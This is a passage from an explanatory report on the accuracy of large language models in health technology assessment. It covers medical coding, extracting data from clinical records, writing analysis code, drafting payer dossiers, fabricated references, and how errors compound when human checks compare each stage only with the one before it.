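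An early test found that LLMs often recall these codes incorrectly. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, gave models from 2023 the official descriptions of more than 27,000 diagnosis and procedure codes and asked for the matching codes. GPT-4 did best, but it gave the exact code for only 34% of the diagnoses in the US version of ICD-10. About 12% of its answers, or 18.5% of the wrong ones, were codes that do not exist. Others were real codes but too vague. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024), GPT-4 received the description "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction" and returned the code for "nodular prostate".

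GPT-4 got 76% of codes right in a sample weighted towards those the hospitals used most, probably because common codes appear more often in training text. Soroush and colleagues did not let the models look anything up, so the results measure recall and are weak evidence of how a current system with access to the official list would perform.

A study needs a whole list of codes, which is harder to produce than a single code. *Retrieve, Then Classify* (Mukherjee, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on a public US collection of 11,803 code lists. Given only a list's name and the permitted coding systems, GPT-4o found 10% of the correct codes on average. Of the codes it returned, 48.6% appeared nowhere in the collection. The paper counts these as fabricated, although some may be real codes that no published list uses. GPT-4o did worst on lists of medicines, which tend to be long, with an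 F1 score of almost zero.

GPT-4o did much better when it could choose from candidate codes. For 95 lists of up to 50 codes, the researchers supplied all the codes from the ten published lists with the most similar names. Recall rose from 9% to 46% and the F1 score from 0.09 to 0.29, so the model could identify many codes that it could not generate unaided. But it could select only from the codes supplied, and across the full test the ten similar lists contained just 55% of the correct codes on average.

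An invented code is harmful mainly because the real code that should have been there is missing, and nothing in the finished list shows the omission. The invented code does little harm by itself because no patient has it, and software can catch it by checking it against the official list.

LLMs are more useful for extending a list that clinicians have started. In *Using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms*, an LLM proposed extra search terms for the conditions that make up a general health score. The terms matched 514 diagnosis codes in the patients' records, and at least one of two clinicians endorsed 421 of them (82%). The extended list matched almost twice as many codes as the clinicians' original list. The clinicians rejected pulmonary hypertension, which the LLM had added, because it was not relevant to the score. They also rejected one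 condition that came from their own original terms, diabetes insipidus, which is a disorder of water balance largely unrelated to ordinary diabetes.

### When half the selected patients do not have the disease

Medical codes are often too crude to select patients, so an LLM may read the records and decide who qualifies. Suppose it checks the records of 10,000 patients for a condition that 5% of them have, with 95% recall and 95% specificity. It would select 475 patients who have the condition and 475 who don't.

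| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 475 | 475 | 950 |
| Not selected | 25 | 9,025 | 9,050 |

Half of the patients the LLM selects do not have the condition, because it makes errors at the same rate in patients with and without the condition, and there are 19 times as many patients without it. The LLM's accuracy is 95%, but McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that a model that labels every patient "negative" is just as accurate at this prevalence.

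If the 475 real patients live two years on average and the others live eight, the study's average survival will be five years. This would make current care look far better than it is and the new drug look less worthwhile.

Raising the specificity to 99% cuts the number of wrongly selected patients from 475 to 95, so 83% of the selected patients would have the condition. A person could also read the 950 selected records, which is much less work than reading all 10,000, but this would not recover the 25 missed patients. Those patients may be unusual. For example, someone who died soon after diagnosis has a short record with little for an LLM to find, and leaving out such patients makes survival look longer.

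### Reading the doctors' notes

The stage of a cancer, whether it has progressed and why a patient stopped treatment are often recorded only in free text. Hospitals and data companies employ abstractors, who are trained to find these facts in a record and enter them in a table. An LLM can do the same job if it receives the notes, a definition of each variable and the permitted answers. The task resembles extracting data from published papers, but doctors' notes, unlike papers, are not written for strangers, and they repeat, contradict each other and leave things out. Even a plain phrase can be ambiguous. *Training and validation of CARAai*, by the data company ConcertAI, gives the example of "stage 3", which may refer to cancer or to kidney disease.

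Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, compared five LLMs with registry staff at a large health system in North Carolina, using eight variables and 5,939 patients with seven types of cancer. The best models had F1 scores of about 0.8 for tumour grade, stage and side of the body. They did almost as well on variables with dozens of possible answers, such as the exact site of the tumour. They did much worse on dates, giving the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment only about 55% of the time and coming within 30 days about 85% of the time.

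These results may overstate how well the LLM would perform in a new study. The typical patient had 202 reports, and LLMs tend to do worse when they receive too much text. So the researchers kept only five relevant types of report, from 60 days before the diagnosis to a year after it, which left a median of 39 per patient. This filter relied on the date of diagnosis, which the registry already contained. In a new study, the LLM may have to find that date itself.

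As with assessing risk of bias, LLMs are better at finding a stated fact than at judging what it means. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* tested several LLMs on 300 German radiology reports. All were about as good as people at identifying the organs to which a cancer had spread, but worse at classifying how the cancer had responded to treatment. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), the best of 22 models was about as accurate as junior medical students on reports of stroke procedures, and generally did better than staff without clinical training.

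Human review is not always a reliable standard either. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025), several of the LLM's correct answers were counted as false positives because human reviewers had mislabelled the records. Having clinicians correct an LLM's output may work best. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, four clinicians each reviewed ten patients by hand and corrected an LLM's output for ten more. The LLM linked each value to its source in the notes, and correcting its output was faster and more accurate than manual review.

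### Flatiron Health's comparisons with human abstractors

Much of the evidence on cancer records comes from Flatiron Health, a company that compiles research data from them. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes VALID, the company's three-part method for testing LLM-extracted data. Flatiron first compares the LLM with expert abstractors on each variable. It then runs automated checks for contradictions and implausible values. Finally, analysts repeat a study with the LLM's data to see whether the result matches that from human-extracted data or an outside source.

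For the first part, two people abstract each record independently. Flatiron can then score both the LLM and a human abstractor against a separate set of answers, instead of assuming that the human is always right. An F1 score of 0.80 is a good result if trained abstractors score 0.82, even though it looks poor on its own.

Cohen, Krismer and Magee (2025), in *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events*, applied this approach to 14 cancers. The LLM came close to the abstractors at finding when a cancer had progressed, and the two sets of data gave nearly identical estimates of progression-free survival. Borfitz (2025) reports in *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models* that the LLM did less well on endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer. It had trouble telling a patient's first tests for advanced disease from a later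 progression, and people struggle with the same cases.

Two later studies covered prostate cancer. In May 2026, Ward, Qian and colleagues, in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer (PC) Real-World...*, reported on 373,524 US patients. The LLM's F1 scores were between 0.5% and 2.1% below those of abstractors. In November, Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues, in *Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model (LLM)-/Machine Learning (ML)-Extracted...*, reported similar results for 13,901 UK patients. Both compared median survival in the LLM's data with median survival in human data:

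| Patients | LLM data, months (95% interval) | Human data, months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| US, hormone-blocking drug | 25.3 (24.9–25.8) | 24.4 (23.7–25.1) |
| US, PARP inhibitor (a targeted drug) | 15.8 (13.9–17.2) | 15.9 (14.5–17.8) |
| UK, hormone-blocking drug | 44.8 (41.5–47.8) | 42.3 (38.7–47.8) |
| UK, taxane chemotherapy | 37.1 (33.3–42.0) | 37.0 (33.1–44.6) |

These results agree closely. Chance could easily explain the largest gap, 2.5 months. But at a utility of 0.7, that gap would equal 0.15 QALYs, slightly more than the 0.13 that would push the lung cancer drug above NICE's standard range. The UK data also looked plausible. Only 0.3% of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis had undergone prostate removal, compared with 15.2% of those whose cancer had returned and spread later. One-year survival at the most advanced stage was 85.4%, close to the 84.3% in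 the national cancer registry.

Flatiron ran all these tests on its own data, and the results are in conference abstracts. Overall survival is also an easy test, because it doesn't depend on when the cancer progressed. The 14-cancer study did test progression, but an average over all patients can agree well even if the LLM dates progression too early in one treatment group and too late in the other.

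Even if the LLM extracts the notes perfectly, it can miss events that doctors did not record. In prostate cancer, a rise in the blood marker PSA often signals progression. In *Customization of a Large Language Model Approach*, Magee, Ward and colleagues added PSA results to the doctors' notes and found that 20% to 36% of patients, depending on the stage of treatment, had at least one progression that appeared only in the PSA results. It is less clear how much these events matter, since a change of treatment or death followed 23% to 33% of them, compared with 41% to 57% of the progressions that doctors had recorded.

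### Wrong dates and silent notes

*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) extracted 60 variables from cancer patients' documents, most with more than 90% accuracy. Dates can be harder to extract because a single note may mention the dates of a scan, the visit and an operation five years earlier. Accuracy for dates ranged from 40% to 95%, depending on the type of event. Accepting any date within a month of the correct one raised accuracy by up to 45 percentage points.

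A one-month error matters more when the time being measured is short. It makes little difference in a group that survives two years, but Magee and colleagues found a progression-free survival of only 3.2 months in one group of patients whose cancer had spread to the liver, and 30 days is almost a third of that. Errors in both directions may largely cancel out. But if the LLM regularly takes the date of the next appointment instead of the date of the scan, the errors will not cancel out, because they all make progression look late.

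Even an error of a few days can put events in the wrong order. If a treatment appears to start the day after the progression it was meant to prevent, software may drop the patient or assign the progression to the previous drug. Flatiron Health's *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* warns that, because of such errors, a dataset can score well on every variable and still be implausible as a whole. Checking the order of events takes very little effort and should catch many of these cases.

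Missing information is harder to handle. If no note mentions progression, the cancer may have been stable, or the patient may have gone to another hospital. Borfitz mentions older Americans who spend the winter in Florida and see a different doctor there. Suppose 1,000 patients start a treatment and 300 progress within a year, but a fifth of those progressions are recorded only at other hospitals. An LLM that assumes no progression when the notes don't mention it will find 240, or 24% instead of 30%.

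A better analysis counts each patient only up to their last visit, but this requires the LLM to return "not documented" as a separate answer from "no". In Fuchs and colleagues' study, the three better models occasionally left a value blank, often explaining that there was not enough information, while the two weakest were more likely to guess. The scoring counted a blank as an error, although in a real-world study a blank is much safer than a guess. The study also did not test the problem of patients who go elsewhere, because it included only people who had their diagnosis and all their first treatment within the same system.

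### Writing the analysis code

Once the data are in a table, an LLM can write the code to analyse them, as one did for the kidney-transplant study in the first section. The extraction tests above do not cover this step, and a badly designed analysis can still give wrong results even if the data are perfect.

A common mistake is to start follow-up at the wrong time. Suppose a new drug has no effect. Patients die at a constant rate and live 24 months on average after diagnosis, and half of those still alive at six months start the drug. An LLM writes code that calculates everyone's survival as `death_date - diagnosis_date`. This looks reasonable, but for treated patients it includes the six months they lived before starting the drug.

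| | Patients who got the drug | Patients who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival from diagnosis | 30 months | 20 months |
| Average further survival, among those alive at six months | 24 months | 24 months |

The ineffective drug appears to add ten months of life because patients had to survive six months to receive it, while everyone who died earlier was placed in the comparison group. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. The code runs without an error message and produces the result the company hoped for.

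The usual protection is target trial emulation, in which researchers describe the randomised trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, what treatments they would get and when follow-up would begin, and then imitate it with the records. In a trial, patients qualify, receive a treatment and start follow-up at the same moment, so the analysis must align these three dates too. An LLM can write the code for this, but the prompt should specify the start date rather than leave the LLM to choose it.

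Doctors may also give a new drug to their fitter patients, so analysts adjust for differences such as age, disease stage and general health. LLMs can help by finding measures of fitness in the notes when the coded data lack them. But the code must adjust only for things that were true before treatment started. If it adjusts for whether the tumour shrank, it removes part of the benefit the study is meant to measure.

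A good test is to run the code on simulated patients for whom the drug has no effect. The correct result is no difference, but the code in the example would report a difference of ten months.

### Why errors that differ between groups are the worst kind

Extraction errors also affect the comparison itself. Suppose 10% of patients on current care and 5% of patients on the new drug have a serious event, such as a heart attack, within a year. The risk ratio is 5% divided by 10%, or 0.50, so the drug halves the risk. If *p* is the true share of patients with an event, the share that an LLM finds is

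$$p_{\text{found}} = \text{recall} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

With a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the LLM finds events in 13.5% of patients on current care (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) and in 9.25% of those on the new drug. The risk ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.69. The table shows the effect of lower specificity in only one group, assuming equal group sizes.

| Errors | Events found, current care | Events found, new drug | Risk ratio | Overall accuracy |
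|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | 0.50 | 100% |
| Recall 90%, specificity 95% in both groups | 13.5% | 9.25% | 0.69 | 94.6% |
| Specificity 90% on the new drug only | 13.5% | 14% | 1.04 | 92.3% |
| Specificity 90% on current care only | 18% | 9.25% | 0.51 | 92.4% |
| Specificity 85% on current care only | 22.5% | 9.25% | 0.41 | 90.1% |

When the errors are the same in both groups, they pull the risk ratio towards 1, so the drug looks less effective than it is. An analyst who knows this can say which way the result is wrong. But if the events are side effects, the same errors make a harmful drug look safer than it is.

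When errors differ between the treatment groups, the estimated benefit can be too small or too large. A drop in specificity of five percentage points for the new drug alone makes the estimated benefit disappear. The same drop for current care alone gives almost the right answer by coincidence, and a larger drop exaggerates the benefit. Overall accuracy does not distinguish these cases, since it is 92.3% when the risk ratio is 1.04 and 92.4% when it is 0.51.

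False positives cause most of the error in the risk ratio in this example. If specificity were 100% and recall 90% in both groups, the LLM would find events in 9% and 4.5% of patients, and the risk ratio would still be 0.50. When events are rare, most patients don't have one, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false positives than real events.

Specificity can differ between groups, even with the same LLM and the same prompt. Patients on a new drug often have more appointments, and so more notes. Suppose each note has a 1% chance of making the LLM report an event that did not happen. With five notes per patient, about 5% of the patients without an event get a false one (1 − 0.99⁵), so specificity is about 95%. With ten notes, almost 10% do, and specificity falls to about 90%.

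Researchers can correct for errors if they know how common they are in each group. A person checks a sample of records, measures the recall and specificity, and reverses the formula:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{found}} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the new drug in the third row, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, which is the true 5%. But if the sample happens to put specificity at 92% instead of 90%, the corrected figure is 7.3% and the risk ratio 0.73 instead of 0.50, so the sample has to be large. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* acknowledges that checking even some of the records is expensive, and recommends statistical methods that get more information from a small sample.

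### Differences between hospitals and patients

Patients in the groups being compared are often treated in different places. A teaching hospital may adopt a new drug first, while smaller hospitals continue with the old one. If an LLM extracts data more accurately from one hospital's notes than from another's, its errors will then differ between the treatments.

Evidence on how well LLMs transfer between hospitals is limited. *Routine laboratory trajectories* tested its extraction on only 14 documents from four outside institutions. The extraction mostly still worked, but accuracy for medicine names and doses was slightly lower than on the original hospital's documents. *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports* notes that most published tests use idealised conditions, although pathology reports vary widely in structure and wording between institutions and over time.

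Accuracy can also vary between diseases. *Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records* used older language models, which classify text rather than generate it, to find cancer progression in Canadian patients' records. The two better models found 87% to 94% of cases in breast cancer, but only 73% to 79% in colorectal cancer.

An average over all patients can hide poor performance on one group, especially if another group is large and easy. A hospital network in South Australia developed a model, also of the older kind, to assign diagnosis and procedure codes. According to *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network*, its F1 score was 71% across all hospital stays, but 58% without the many routine dialysis visits, which are simple to code.

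Flatiron has checked for differences between patient groups in breast cancer data. Borfitz reports that the LLM's recall was lower for patients aged 75 and over. Compared with White patients, recall was higher for Black patients and precision was higher for Latino patients. These differences were slight, but the age difference could still matter in a comparison of treatments, because doctors often give older patients gentler ones.

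McKinney and colleagues recommend testing an LLM at other hospitals and planning separate analyses by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, ask researchers to report the model version, how closely the human annotators agreed, and whether data quality checks were similar across institutions and social groups. Researchers comparing two drugs should also report accuracy separately for each treatment group, because a difference in accuracy between the groups changes the risk ratio.

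The usual test samples are too small to detect a difference in specificity between groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% in one group and 90% in the other, researchers would need to check about 435 patients without an event in each group. Ward and colleagues' test sets had 349 to 500 patients in total. That is enough to compare an LLM with abstractors overall, but researchers could easily miss a difference large enough to erase the drug's benefit in the example.

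### Keeping patient data private

Doctors' notes contain names, dates and other personal details. Privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe restrict who may process these notes and how, so a hospital cannot simply paste them into a public chatbot.

One solution is to run the LLM on the hospital's own computers. This limits the choice to models that anyone can download, but the loss of accuracy may be small. In Fuchs and colleagues' study, the open model GPT-OSS-120b often performed close to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cost about 45 times as much to run. The two smallest open models did much worse.

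Hospitals can also remove identifying details before an outside model sees the text. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, software at five academic hospitals removed these details from breast cancer records before they went to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dates help identify people, but survival analysis requires them. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days keeps the intervals correct. Deleting the dates, or shifting each one separately, would ruin the analysis.

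Some developers train models without real notes. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) used synthetic notes to train a model that assigns diagnosis codes. The model found most of the relevant codes but also suggested too many wrong ones, so a person would still have to choose among its suggestions.

Privacy rules also limit who can check the results. A reviewer can look up a figure from a published paper, but usually has no access to a patient's notes. *A framework for evaluating performance of LLM-based extraction* (Seidl-Rathkopf, Schwarz and Viani, 2025) describes a GDPR-compliant platform where two experts in the UK or Germany can independently extract data from the same record. An HTA body normally sees only the totals in the finished study, so it depends on the company to run this kind of check and report the error rates for each treatment group.

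## Writing the report and the submission to the payer

The company now has its review, its economic model and perhaps a study of hospital records, and it has to explain them in writing to the committee that decides on funding. LLMs can draft most of the text. A mistake in the text can change how much the committee trusts the model's ICER and which patients it thinks the result applies to, although the ICER itself stays the same.

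### From tables to a dossier

| Document | What it contains | What the LLM works from |
|---|---|---|
| Review report | How the team searched, what it included and what it found | Search logs, extraction tables |
| Model report | Structure, inputs, assumptions and results | Specification, code, results tables |
| HTA dossier | The full case for funding | Both reports and the trial reports |
| Adaptation for another country | The same case with local treatments, prices and rules | An earlier dossier, local guidelines |
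| Plain-language summary | The main findings for patients and the public | The dossier |

Many companies first write a global value dossier, a master document that their national offices then adapt. The amount of writing is growing. Since January 2025, new cancer drugs have gone through a joint clinical assessment for the European Union, and Baser reports an official estimate of about 50 joint assessments of medicines in 2026.

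*Automated HTA Draft Dossier Generation and Quality Assurance* (Wasielewski, Jost and colleagues) describes a drafting system from the drug company Roche. Each section of the dossier has its own prompt. The LLM writes text and tables from the prompt, the uploaded sources and the sections it has already drafted. The system then compares each citation with its source, corrects the draft, and either passes the section or sends it back for another round.

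Wasielewski and colleagues tested the system on six past dossiers. Most sections needed citation corrections because the LLM had claimed more than the sources supported. Between 30% and 40% of sections passed after one round of corrections and about 90% after two, so a dossier with 20 sections would still have about two failing sections. A senior medical writer reviewed the output, but the team does not report how many errors remained in the sections that passed.

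### References that do not exist

A draft of the lung cancer dossier might say that patients on current care live two years on average and cite a 2023 article that does not exist, although the oncologist and journal it names are real. If the economic model uses the same figure, nobody can trace it to a source.

Baser found no documented case of a fabricated reference in a submission to an HTA body or drug regulator. This is only slightly reassuring, because apparently nobody has audited submissions for fabricated references. Such references have also already appeared in a US federal health report and an expert's statement to a court.

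Fabricated references are also becoming more common in published papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit in The Lancet by Topaz and colleagues. They checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 that matched no existing publication. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but in an article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

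Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a much higher rate using a different method. They searched for the title of every reference in 2.5 million papers. Some titles had no match even before LLMs became common, so they counted only the increase in unmatched titles since then as fabricated. They estimated about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025 across four collections of papers. In PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles, the rate reached 0.27% of references by August 2025, or about one in 370, compared with about one in 24,000 over the whole period of the Lancet audit.

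The different dates explain part of this gap. The Lancet audit also left out references without a PubMed identifier, according to Practical Neurology, and an article that doesn't exist is probably less likely to have one. Automated counts can be badly wrong too. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) estimated that 17% of references in surveys of LLM research were fabricated. A corrected version, based on the source files of 50 surveys, lowered the estimate to about 0.14%.

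Neither large audit can show that an LLM produced a particular fake reference, since businesses that sell fraudulent papers also invent references. But Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of fake references in papers whose wording suggested LLM use.

*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* tested LLMs on an update to a lymphoma guideline, a document closer to a dossier. The drafts looked plausible, but reviewers found 62 errors in GPT's output and 36 in Gemini's, as well as 12 nonexistent studies in GPT's output.

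### Real references that do not support the sentence

The draft might also say that most patients prefer tablets to infusions and cite a real trial that measured only survival. Software that checks whether the reference exists will not catch this error.

*Development and Validation of a Variable-Based AI Prompt Framework* (2026) gives one of the few counts of how often references support claims written by AI. In two AI-drafted sections of German dossiers, the references fully supported 62 of 64 claims and partly supported the other two. This is a good result, but the sample is small enough that the true rate of unsupported claims could still be almost 5%, or about 25 in a dossier with 500 claims.

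### Numbers that differ between text and table

A dossier gives the same result in many places. Suppose the team corrects an input late in the process and the ICER rises from £30,000 to £36,000. The results table has the new figure, but the LLM drafts the summary from an older file. Anyone who reads only the summary will think the ICER is within NICE's standard range, when the corrected figure is above it.

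In the lymphoma test, GPT extracted the wrong study data 15 times. When the drafts gave a result for a specific endpoint (an outcome the study measured), Gemini was right in 20 of 23 cases and GPT in 16 of 26.

One protection is to have the LLM write a placeholder, such as `{ICER_main}`, for each important number and let ordinary software fill in the value from the economic model. This keeps the text and tables consistent, although the LLM could still put a placeholder in the wrong sentence.

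### Dropped caveats and stretched findings

Suppose a trial found that the lung cancer drug delayed progression by four months compared with chemotherapy but did not improve quality of life. The patients were all under 75 and had received no earlier treatment. An LLM shortens this to "The drug delays progression by four months in advanced lung cancer." This summary omits the quality-of-life result and extends the finding to older and previously treated patients, whom the trial did not study.

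*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. A conclusion counted as broad if it made an unqualified claim about a whole group, described the result in the present tense or recommended an action. Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20% had a broad conclusion. The table shows how often the LLM summaries of those abstracts had one.

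| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table except Claude more likely to draw broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee could not explain why. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower with the models' randomness at its lowest setting than at a typical one.

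They also compared LLM summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's news service. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the LLMs, but the difference in how often broad conclusions appeared was smaller. If 30% of the experts' summaries had one, for example, 68% of the LLMs' summaries would, a little over twice as many.

Some of these changes are minor, such as replacing "did not increase" with "does not increase", but others would matter to a payer. One trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled young people's blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" and omitted both the 26-week limit and the body mass index result.

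Current models may do better than those Peters and Chin-Yee tested up to March 2025, but most of the newer models in their study did worse than the older ones. In the lymphoma test, both models often described modest benefits as "practice-changing". The problem may be worst in plain-language summaries, because the LLM has to remove most of the detail.

### Assumptions stated as facts

A model report might say, "We assumed that the benefit continues after the trial," and an LLM might shorten this to "The benefit continues after the trial." The numbers in the summary would still be correct, but the reader would no longer know that the ICER of £30,000 depends on an assumption and would be about £36,000 if the benefit ended with the trial.

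There seems to be no published count of how often this happens in AI-drafted dossiers. A reviewer can look for it by checking how the text describes each assumption listed in the model's specification.

### Few tests of whole dossiers

There are few tests of AI-drafted dossiers, and most are reported in conference abstracts by companies that make, sell or use the tools. They tend to measure time saved or reviewers' opinions instead of errors.

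Sood, Kaur and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to draft a dossier for US insurers from 110 documents (*Automated AMCP Dossier Development Using a Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)-Based Multi-Agent Approach*). They report that the draft was about 90% complete and took about 80% less time than manual work. On a five-point scale, experts strongly agreed that the content was accurate, but this rating doesn't measure how many errors the draft contained. Every section contained repetition.

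Gofman and Sharma's *From Pilot to Platform* reports about 95% accuracy in extracting the key evidence for three chapters of a value dossier. At that rate, a dossier with 400 extracted facts would contain about 20 errors.

*Harnessing Generative Artificial Intelligence for Global Value Dossier Development*, by Atkinson, Ashman and colleagues, had a better design. Separate teams prepared the same section with and without AI, and the senior reviewers did not know which draft was which. The AI-assisted team finished the outline in 62% (5.7 hours) less time. Almost all the savings came from producing the first version, because reviewing and refining it took about as long as usual. The abstract gives results only for the outline, which contains far fewer facts than a full draft.

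Adapting a dossier to another country can also introduce errors, because text that was correct in the original may not apply there. For example, a draft for Germany may keep a comparator that only English hospitals use. In *An Integrated Three-Platform AI Workflow for EU Joint Clinical Assessment* (2026), experts found that the country-specific context and the arguments about clinical relevance needed more work. An earlier test, *Evaluating Large Language Models' (LLM) Performance in Content Generation* (2024), found incomplete or incorrect text when a drug's label covered several diseases.

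*HTA-Bench* may provide better evidence. It compares AI drafts with experts' versions on seven real German tasks, including full dossier modules. Another LLM scores them. Although it was calibrated against human judgments, it could still miss the same subtle errors as the LLM that wrote the drafts.

### Does human review make drafting safe?

Some of these errors are much easier to find than others:

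| Error | How to find it |
|---|---|
| The reference does not exist | Search a database, which software can do |
| A number differs from the table | Compare the two, which software can do |
| The reference does not support the sentence | Read the source |
| A caveat is missing or the finding covers too many patients | Read the source and know which details matter |
| An assumption appears as a fact | Compare the text with the model report |

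Even the database search needs some human help. After automatic matching and cleaning, Zhao and colleagues found no match for 1.54% of references, including many real ones. At that rate, a person would have to look up about five references in a dossier of 300.

Drafting can be seen as low-risk because the analysis is already finished. The company also has the sources, several people normally read the text before submission, and the external group can examine the economic model itself. *Beyond efficiency* classifies summarising, translating and formatting as relatively low-risk uses that simple checks can often validate. Participants at the policy forum that Trowman and colleagues describe also saw reformatting a document as far less risky than using AI in funding decisions.

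The argument against drafting with AI is that fluent text makes reviewers less careful. They are more likely to recheck a clumsy sentence than a polished one with a correctly formatted reference. Writing a paragraph by hand also requires reading the sources, so the writer knows which caveats to include, whereas someone who edits an AI draft may never open the sources.

There is some evidence from academic publishing that expert readers miss fabricated references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated references in 53 papers that a leading AI conference had accepted after three to five experts reviewed each paper. Zhao and colleagues traced preprints to their published versions, which still contained 85% of the fabricated references. But peer reviewers rarely check references one by one, so a company that pays someone to do so should catch far more.

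Writers' preferences are not a good guide to accuracy. *Agentic AI Assistant Boosts Writer Engagement and Content Uptake vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Wiehe, Woeste and Cuk, describes a pilot in which five professional writers used an AI agent and a simpler retrieval-augmented generation tool on live dossiers. The writers copied about 1.7 times as much text from the agent, but the pilot did not measure which tool's text was more accurate.

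Drafting is therefore low-risk when the LLM only changes the format, or when someone checks every claim against its source. The checker needs the source because a missing caveat can't be seen by reading the draft alone. Such an omission matters most for a drug whose ICER is within NICE's standard range, where NICE also considers how certain the ICER is. Under NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025), the submitting organisation is fully accountable for the content, including any misleading sentence written by an LLM.

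### Confidential prices and data

A submission may include a secret discount or unpublished trial results. Pasting these into a public chatbot sends them to another company's computers, which may store them. Trowman and colleagues report concerns that uncertainty about how such data are stored and later used could compromise confidential data sharing.

NICE's principles recommend encryption, limits on who has access, and either secure connections to outside models or models that run on the organisation's own computers. They also suggest logging how people use the system.

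Deleting the price from the prompt may not be enough to hide it. Suppose the draft gives the lung cancer drug's ICER as £30,000 and its health gain as 0.9 QALYs, so the extra cost is £27,000. If the text also says that all other costs add £7,000, the drug must cost £20,000. If the public list price is £32,000, anyone can work out that the discount is 37.5%. The company would have to replace the ICER and some of the costs with placeholders too.

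A drafting tool that searches all of a company's past submissions may also find the confidential English price and put it in a document for another country. Keeping each country's confidential files in a separate store prevents this, but an instruction to the LLM not to mention the price might fail.

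## How errors pass between stages and what human checks catch

A number in a dossier has usually been through extraction, modelling and writing. Reviewers often check each stage only against the one before it, so a wrong number that gets past the first check is likely to pass the later ones too.

### How a wrong number becomes an accepted input

In the first section's example, someone copied the utility on the lung cancer drug as 0.8 instead of 0.7, which cut the ICER from £30,000 to £22,500. An extraction tool could make the same mistake by reading the wrong row of a table. This is what reviewers would then see:

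| Stage | What the reviewer checks | Compared with | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 0.8 in the extraction table | The published paper | No |
| Choice of inputs | 0.8 in the input list | The extraction table | Yes |
| Coding | 0.8 in the code | The input list | Yes |
| Results | ICER of £22,500 | A second version of the model | Yes |
| Writing | £22,500 in the dossier | The results table | Yes |

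Only the first check can find the error, because the other four don't involve going back to the paper. They can still make the number seem well tested.

Later stages can correct some screening errors but not others. If a tool wrongly keeps an abstract, someone will probably reject the study after reading the full text, but if it wrongly rejects one, nobody looks at the study again. These losses add up across stages. If the search, the abstract screening and the full-text screening each lose 5% of the relevant studies, about 34 of 40 remain (40 × 0.95³).

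Errors in a model's inputs add up too. If a model has 60 inputs, each is 98% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 60 are right is only 30%:

$$0.98^{60} \approx 0.30$$

Each of the 60 inputs would have to be 99.9% likely to be right for there to be a 95% chance that all of them are. In practice, errors often come in groups, because a tool that misreads one table may get several inputs wrong. That makes a perfect set of inputs more likely than 30%, but a flawed set then contains more errors.

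People would also struggle to reach 98% accuracy. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) reports that about 15% of the data items in systematic reviews contain errors, though most are minor, such as rounding mistakes. Errors in a small share of items can also affect a much larger share of studies. In *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, the AI's extraction differed from the human one in about 0.9% of fields, but those fields were spread over 3 of the 15 studies.

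### When one system runs the whole review

In a conventional review, a librarian hands over the search results, the screeners produce a list of included studies, and the extractors produce a table. Each handover gives someone a reason to look at the work so far. An agent that runs the whole review can return just a finished report. Even if it saves the search results and the list of exclusions, it can finish the review without anyone opening them.

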